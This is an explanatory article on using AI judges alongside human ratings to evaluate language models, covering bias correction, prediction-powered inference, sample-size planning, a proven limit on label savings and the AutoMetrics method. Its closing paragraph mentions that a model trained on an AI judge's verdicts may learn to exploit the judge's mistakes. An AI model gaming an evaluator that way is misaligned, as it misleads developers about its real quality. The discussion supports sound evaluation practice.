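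A developer doesn't have to choose between AI and human ratings. A judge can rate everything while people rate a random sample, and the sample shows how far off the judge is:

estimate = average AI rating of all outputs + average of (human rating − AI rating) in the sample

Suppose a judge approves 78% of 10,000 answers. People check a random 200 of them and approve 74%, while the judge approved 82% of the same 200. The judge was 8 points too lenient, so the corrected estimate is 70%. This is lower than the human figure of 74% because the judge's ratings suggest that the 200 answers were better than average.

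People must rate the sample without seeing the judge's verdicts. Dietz cites research in which people who saw a machine's answer first tended to agree with it even when it was wrong.

The corrected estimate has no bias, however poor the judge is, but a poor judge can make it noisier than the human ratings alone. If AI and human ratings are equally spread out, this happens when their correlation is below 0.5. Researchers avoid it by giving the AI ratings a weight $\lambda$. Let $h$ be a human rating and $a$ an AI rating of the same output. With unlimited AI ratings, the average of $a$ is known exactly, and the variance of the estimate from $n$ human ratings is

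$$\frac{\text{Var}(h - \lambda a)}{n} = \frac{\text{Var}(h) - 2\lambda\,\text{Cov}(h,a) + \lambda^2\,\text{Var}(a)}{n}$$

This variance is smallest when $\lambda = \text{Cov}(h,a)/\text{Var}(a)$. It then equals $(1 - r^2)\,\text{Var}(h)/n$, where $r$ is the correlation between human and AI ratings. The AI ratings predict a share $r^2$ of the variation in human ratings, which reduces the number of human labels needed for the same precision by that share. A correlation of 0.7 reduces the number by 49%, and a correlation of 0.3 reduces it by 9%. A 90% reduction requires a correlation of about 0.95.

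Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018) used this method with the metrics of their day in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) note in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that the method made human labels only around 10% more efficient. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3, close to what Böhm and colleagues found for ROUGE on single summaries.

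In 2023 Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues developed the approach into a general method, prediction-powered inference, which researchers have since applied to AI judges. Dorner and colleagues report that the gain in effective sample size in such studies rarely exceeded 50% and never reached 100%. This means that using AI judges rarely reduced the number of human labels needed by more than a third, and never by as much as half.

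Disagreement between annotators also limits the saving. In the earlier example, the two annotators' ratings had a correlation of 0.36, so even a perfect judge could save at most 36% of the labels. Asking annotators clearer questions might then save more money than improving the judge.

### How many human reviews are needed

Kim uses the same idea to plan studies. She objects to the common practice of checking an AI judge against human ratings once, on a convenient sample, then discarding those ratings and relying on the judge. In her design, the study still estimates human ratings, and the AI ratings only make the estimate more precise. The researchers choose at random which outputs people review, so the estimate stays valid even if the judge predicts human ratings badly.

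If a study would need $n^*$ human ratings without a judge, and the judge rates $N$ outputs, Kim's formula for the number of human ratings $n$ can be rearranged as

$$n = \frac{N}{1 + \dfrac{N/n^* - 1}{1 - r^2}}$$

For a study that would otherwise need 200 human ratings, this gives the following numbers:

| Correlation between AI and human ratings | 400 AI ratings | 2,000 AI ratings | Unlimited AI ratings |
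|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 191 | 184 | 182 |
| 0.5 | 172 | 154 | 150 |
| 0.7 | 136 | 108 | 102 |
| 0.84 | 93 | 65 | 60 |
| 0.95 | 36 | 22 | 20 |

Adding AI ratings helps much more when the AI judge is good than when it is poor, but even then the benefit soon levels off. At a correlation of 0.84, going from 400 AI ratings to 2,000 saves 28 human ratings, and adding any number beyond that can save at most 5 more. Using the formula also requires knowing the correlation in advance, usually from a small pilot study. If the pilot overestimates it, the main study will have too few human ratings.

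*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that comparisons between models are more fragile than estimates for a single model, because a judge may be more lenient with one model than with another. Suppose model A answers 70% of questions correctly and model B 60%. The judge accepts 90% of the right answers from both, but it accepts 20% of A's wrong answers and 40% of B's, which are more fluent. It will approve 69% of A's answers and 70% of B's. If the developer measured the judge's errors only on A and applied the same correction to B, B's estimated accuracy would be 71%, still ahead of A's 70%. The developer therefore needs human labels for each new model.

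### The factor-of-two limit

Human labels are most needed for new models, which may be better than any available judge. Dorner and colleagues show that a weaker judge can then rank models in exactly the wrong order. For example, a judge might get 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions right and mark models against its own answers. Model A gets those 80 and 5 others right, and model B gets the same 80 and 10 others. Every extra right answer differs from the judge's and is marked wrong, so A scores 95 and B only 90. The right answers of real models do not overlap so neatly, but when the researchers used Llama 3 70B, which was 79% accurate, to mark ten leading models on the knowledge test MMLU, the ranking was badly out of order.

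Human labels can correct the ranking, but Dorner and colleagues proved a limit on how many labels the judge can save. If a share $b$ of the model's outputs is correct, and the share of the judge's verdicts that are right is at least 50% but no higher than $b$, then the correlation $r$ between the verdicts and the human labels satisfies $r^2 \le 0.5$. A judge that is no more accurate than the model it assesses can therefore at most halve the number of human labels needed, however many outputs it rates.

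The reason is that such a judge makes at least as many mistakes as the model does. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong, and each of three judges gives 100 wrong verdicts:

| Judge | Wrong answers it catches | Right answers it rejects | Human labels saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Makes both kinds of mistake equally often | 50 | 50 | 20% |
| Catches every wrong answer | 100 | 100 | 44% |

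Even the best of these judges is wrong in half of its rejections. As the model's error rate approaches zero, the saving in labels from such a judge approaches 50% but never exceeds it. All three judges agree with the truth 90% of the time, including the worthless one that approves everything, so a high agreement rate does not show that a judge will save any labels.

The proof assumes that each output is either right or wrong, that people label a random sample, and that the final estimate must be unbiased. It also treats the judge as a black box. The same limit holds for prediction-powered inference when the judge gives probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts, under a similar condition on its accuracy. In the experiments, the best possible saving stayed below half on MT-Bench, and on MMLU it exceeded half only when much stronger models judged a weak one. With probabilities, it slightly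 exceeded half for a model about 5 percentage points less accurate than the judge. The models tested are now old, but the proof depends only on whether the judge or the model it judges is more accurate.

A judge can exceed the limit when judging is easier than doing the task. If it makes only a fifth as many mistakes as the model, it could save up to 90% of the labels. A rubric written by physicians may make this possible, because checking whether a reply recommends an ambulance is easier than deciding what to recommend. A developer can also accept a biased estimate. Unell and colleagues do so when they estimate a judge's reliability, arguing that an unbiased estimate from few human labels can be too noisy to use. Wei and Jia made the same argument for automatic metrics. In both cases, nobody can tell how large the bias is without more human labels.

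### Building a judge from 80 labels

*AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses human labels to find out which criteria matter. A developer provides a description of the task and fewer than 100 human ratings, which can be as simple as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A language model proposes criteria and rubrics for AI judges, and the program adds suitable metrics from a library of 48. The program then scores the rated outputs with up to 30 candidate metrics, keeps the five that best predict the human ratings, and combines them into a weighted score.

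The researchers tested the method on five tasks. These are the rank correlations (Kendall's) with human ratings or behaviour when Qwen3-32B was the judge:

| Task | One AI judge | AutoMetrics |
|---|---|---|
| Simplifying sentences | 0.294 | 0.316 |
| Helpfulness of chatbot answers | 0.334 | 0.342 |
| Product descriptions | 0.272 | 0.382 |
| Code suggestions | 0.025 | 0.145 |
| Travel plans | 0.276 | 0.365 |

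AutoMetrics did better every time, though the gains for sentences and chatbot answers were small. However, with GPT-4o mini as the judge, its correlation on travel plans was −0.034, against 0.199 for the single judge. Even the best correlation in the table, 0.382, means it put only about 69% of pairs in the right order, ignoring ties. That is accurate enough to track an early prototype, but not to choose between two outputs when the choice matters.

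On the three datasets large enough to test, accuracy levelled off at about 80 labels, but that doesn't mean 80 labels are enough to replace people. Ryan and colleagues warn that with so few labels, a criterion can match the human ratings by accident, and they advise domain experts to remove such criteria. A score built with one language model also works less well with another, so developers should rebuild it when they change judges. If the users who supply the ratings are unrepresentative, the criteria will be unrepresentative too.

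They also used AutoMetrics to improve an airline-booking assistant. An optimiser rewrote the assistant's instructions to raise the AutoMetrics score, and the assistant's success rate on 25 test tasks rose from 60% to 72%. When the optimiser used the true outcome of each task instead, the success rate was 68%. The difference between 72% and 68% is too small to show which method is better. The researchers built the score from true outcomes rather than human opinions, so the experiment does not show what would happen with ratings from people who can be misled.

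### Where human labels can be thinned out

In the 2024 post *Can LLM-based eval replace human evaluation?*, Reiter expects AI judges to replace most studies in which crowdworkers or students rate texts. Many such studies are badly designed, and the raters seldom resemble the people who will use the system. He makes an exception for subtle qualities such as safety. His group could not get language models to reliably reproduce experts' safety ratings of GPT's replies to people struggling with their diets.

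Reiter thinks AI can take over some error marking, but only after experts have marked enough errors to know which to expect, as they have in translation. He doubts a language model would have found the problems that legal experts in a 2024 study marked in AI-written legal texts. He thinks AI judges cannot replace task-based evaluation at all, because it measures what real users do. His view of crowdworkers rests more on experience than on measurement. Dorner and colleagues' proof gives that view some support, because the proof applies equally to crowdworkers who are less accurate than the model they rate.

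People can also review a larger share of some kinds of output than of others. Kim considers 1,000 outputs, 500 each of two kinds, where the judge predicts 80% of the variation in human ratings for the first kind and 30% for the second. To match the precision of 200 human ratings, people need to review only 33 outputs of the first kind and 61 of the second, 94 in all. Reviewing 150 and 45 would be no more precise. For a hospital's summaries, this could mean relying mostly on the judge for readability and having doctors check the facts. But the saving over reviewing both kinds at the same rate is modest, at most about 13% in Kim's examples.

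Developers can therefore most safely reduce human labelling early in development, when a strong judge compares weaker models or checks criteria that people have written, and a wrong verdict does little harm. They cannot reduce it much when a new model may be better than its judge, or when only experts can assess the work. A developer who has trained a model on an AI judge's verdicts also needs new human labels for the final test, because the model may have learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, and the old labels measure only how the judge performed before that training.
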